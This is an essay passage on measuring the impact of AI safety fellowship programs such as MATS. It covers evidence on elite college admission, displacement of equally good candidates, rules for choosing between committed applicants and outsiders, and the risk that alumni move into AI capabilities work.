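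Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university made students about 60% more likely to be in the top 1% of earners at age 33. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) lower this estimate to 50% in the journal version. A 50% increase means that if 10% of these students would have reached the top 1% from a public university, 15% would reach it from an Ivy-Plus college. Attending an Ivy-Plus college also nearly doubled students' chance of attending an elite graduate school and tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on their average rank in the earnings distribution was small and statistically insignificant.

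Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming now has a Substack* (2023) quotes an explanation for the small average effect. Students who miss out usually go to good public universities and end up between the 80th and 90th percentiles of income anyway. Like these students, strong fellowship applicants may do well after a rejection, but perhaps not spectacularly.

These colleges may still affect average income. The early estimate of the effect was 3% of projected income at age 33, which was not statistically significant, according to Business Insider's *9 state universities that could help you earn just as much money*. In *What an Ivy League Education Really Gets You*, Horowitch (2026) reports that the updated paper found average income to be $101,000 higher a decade after graduation. Some of the difference is probably because a few enormous incomes can greatly raise the average in dollars while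 barely changing the average rank.

A placement rate is cruder than an earnings rank because it counts the founder of a research organization and a junior assistant equally. So a program with a small effect on placement could still have a large effect on the outcomes that matter most.

That doesn't justify admitting only the strongest applicants. The colleges had nearly turned down the students in this study, and admission still made them much more likely to reach the top 1%. Chetty and colleagues also found that admission helped students more if their alternatives were weaker, for example if the colleges in their home state sent fewer graduates into the top 1%. This gives fellowships a reason to ask what each applicant would do if rejected.

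### Displacement

Displacement means taking a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, and it reduces what a program adds to the field:

net addition = extra entrants × share of their jobs that nobody equally good would have filled

If someone equally good would otherwise have filled two-thirds of the jobs, the hypothetical fellowship's 18 extra entrants fall to 6. The gain from acceleration shrinks in the same way. The field gains nothing when a fellow starts 6 months early in a job that another candidate would have done just as well during that time, so 20 researcher-years could fall to about 7.

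The person who misses out on a job may find another in the field, possibly by displacing someone else. If the number of jobs is fixed, this continues until somebody leaves the field or never enters it, and the field doesn't grow. If organizations would hire every good person they could find, nobody is displaced. The amount of displacement therefore depends on whether the field is short of people or jobs.

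For junior researchers, it looks more like jobs. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026, which she finds remarkable for such a small field, especially as many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She concludes that the field has plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them, and that new programs would do more good if they trained experienced people or filled other gaps.

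MATS reached a similar conclusion from its interviews, and reported that organizations expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years as AI does more of it. The two sources are not independent, because Żurek relied heavily on material from MATS, especially from Kidd. She had also been in AI safety for only four months, although she asked many more experienced people for comments.

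If a shortage of supervision limits hiring, an extra junior researcher mostly takes a supervisor's time from another junior researcher. An extra senior researcher who can supervise three juniors could add four people to the field, but a placement rate counts each hire as one placement.

However, displacement can be low even when many people apply. According to Żurek, many openings for generalists, such as operations staff, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Many research fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. Someone who meets the standard may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

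Employers could answer much of this question. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. She also suggests looking at how long vacancies last and how often organizations readvertise them. The closest evidence she found came from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

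Displacement matters less for some of the other benefits. A new organization creates jobs, and good screening saves employers time even if they would have filled the post anyway.

### Four ways to fill the places

Suppose a program has 100 places and two kinds of applicant, with plenty of each. For committed applicants, the program raises the chance of entering AI safety from 70% to 85% and leaves the chance of working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful) at about 5%. The outsiders are capable people with few connections to the field. The program raises their chance of entering AI safety from 20% to 50%, but also raises their chance of working on capabilities from 20% to 25%.

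| Admission rule | Placement rate | Extra people in AI safety | Extra people in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected outcome (all committed) | 85% | 15 | 0 |
| Highest expected gain (all outsiders) | 50% | 30 | 5 |
| Lottery for the last 30 places among close committed applicants | 85% | 15 | 0 |
| 20 places reserved for outsiders, the rest for the committed | 78% | 18 | 1 |

Picking the applicants with the highest expected outcomes is the easiest rule to apply, and it produces the best figure to show donors. In this example, it leaves the field with 15 fewer people than picking those with the highest expected gain.

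Selecting the applicants who would gain most from a program is hard, because staff have to predict how each applicant would do with the program and without it, and they can only ever check one of the two predictions. Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants within separate groups, such as people with and without a referee in the field, would give staff some evidence. Applicants will also stop mentioning their alternatives once they hear that a program prefers people who have none. Selecting this way could also lower a program's placement rate, and a program whose rate falls from 85% to 50% may lose its funding before it can explain why.

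The lottery provides a fair comparison group. It only chooses between similar applicants, so it leaves the results unchanged unless staff can tell those applicants apart, in which case it somewhat lowers the quality of the people admitted.

Reserving some places for outsiders is a compromise that protects the program against being wrong about who gains. A program that admits no outsiders cannot learn how much it would help them. With 20 reserved places per cohort and a separate waitlist, it could compare how much outsiders and other participants gained after a few years, then move places towards the group that gained more. Until then, it would have to accept a lower placement rate and persuade some mentors to take people they would not have picked.

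Experienced professionals may be the best outsiders to reserve places for. Żurek writes that organizations hiring senior operations staff usually have to choose between juniors who share their mission and seniors who don't. Someone with ten years of management experience and no contacts in AI safety might have little chance of entering the field without a program, and if she did enter, she would displace fewer people than another new graduate would. Twelve weeks on a stipend may not appeal to her, so a program would probably also have to change its format.

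### Reasons to select on commitment

Programs have two good reasons to prefer committed applicants, even though more of them would have entered the field anyway. Mentors' time is scarce, and a mentor who spends a summer with someone who loses interest might not volunteer again. Outsiders may also need more mentoring. In the example, outsiders gain twice as much as committed applicants, so admitting them produces more additional entrants per hour of mentoring as long as they need less than twice as many hours.

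The other reason is the risk of training people who then work on capabilities. In 2023, MATS responded to critics who feared that programs like it were doing this. It said that it advertised mainly where people already cared about AI risk, required background knowledge, asked applicants to engage with difficult safety questions, and paid much less than an industry internship. These measures keep out people who only want a career in AI, but also many people whose plans a fellowship could change.

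How much that risk matters depends on how harmful capabilities work is. In the example, choosing outsiders adds 15 more people to AI safety and 5 more to capabilities, so it does net harm only if each capabilities researcher cancels out the work of more than 3 safety researchers. MATS estimated in 2023 that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. On that estimate, the 5 extra capabilities researchers would cancel out at most one safety researcher, and the risk would be a poor reason to turn the outsiders away.

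The estimate may understate the harm, though. It assumed that most capabilities researchers do unimportant work, but people who can get into MATS are unlikely to be typical. A few people could also cause most of the harm, just as a few can produce most of the benefit. Some critics count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk. Defenders reply that such a broad accounting should also include the benefits, among them a movement of people working on the problem.

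MATS says its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% work in safety, about 10% work on capabilities. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents (one person) said they worked on capabilities, compared with about 35 people in safety jobs. The figures may differ because alumni have moved into capabilities since the survey, because those in capabilities jobs did not answer it, or because the two figures use different definitions.

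Like a placement rate, the 8 to 1 ratio describes where people ended up, but doesn't measure what MATS changed. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless. If so, some of the alumni in capabilities jobs would have been there anyway, and other alumni might have taken such jobs without MATS. Rejecting a machine learning engineer because she might work on capabilities also does little good if she already does.

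The ratio also can't show whether selecting on commitment helps. To find out, MATS would have to check whether fellows who had been deeply involved in AI safety before applying went into capabilities less often than those who had not. Żurek expects that less committed participants are more likely to leave the field, but notes that a program can also make more difference to them if they stay.

Until someone makes that comparison, a program could require a minimum level of commitment and give no credit for more. Applicants would have to show that they understand the case for AI safety and intend to work on it. Among applicants who meet that minimum, someone with five years of involvement may be no less likely to end up in capabilities work than someone with one year, but the longer involvement suggests that she would have kept trying to enter the field without the program.
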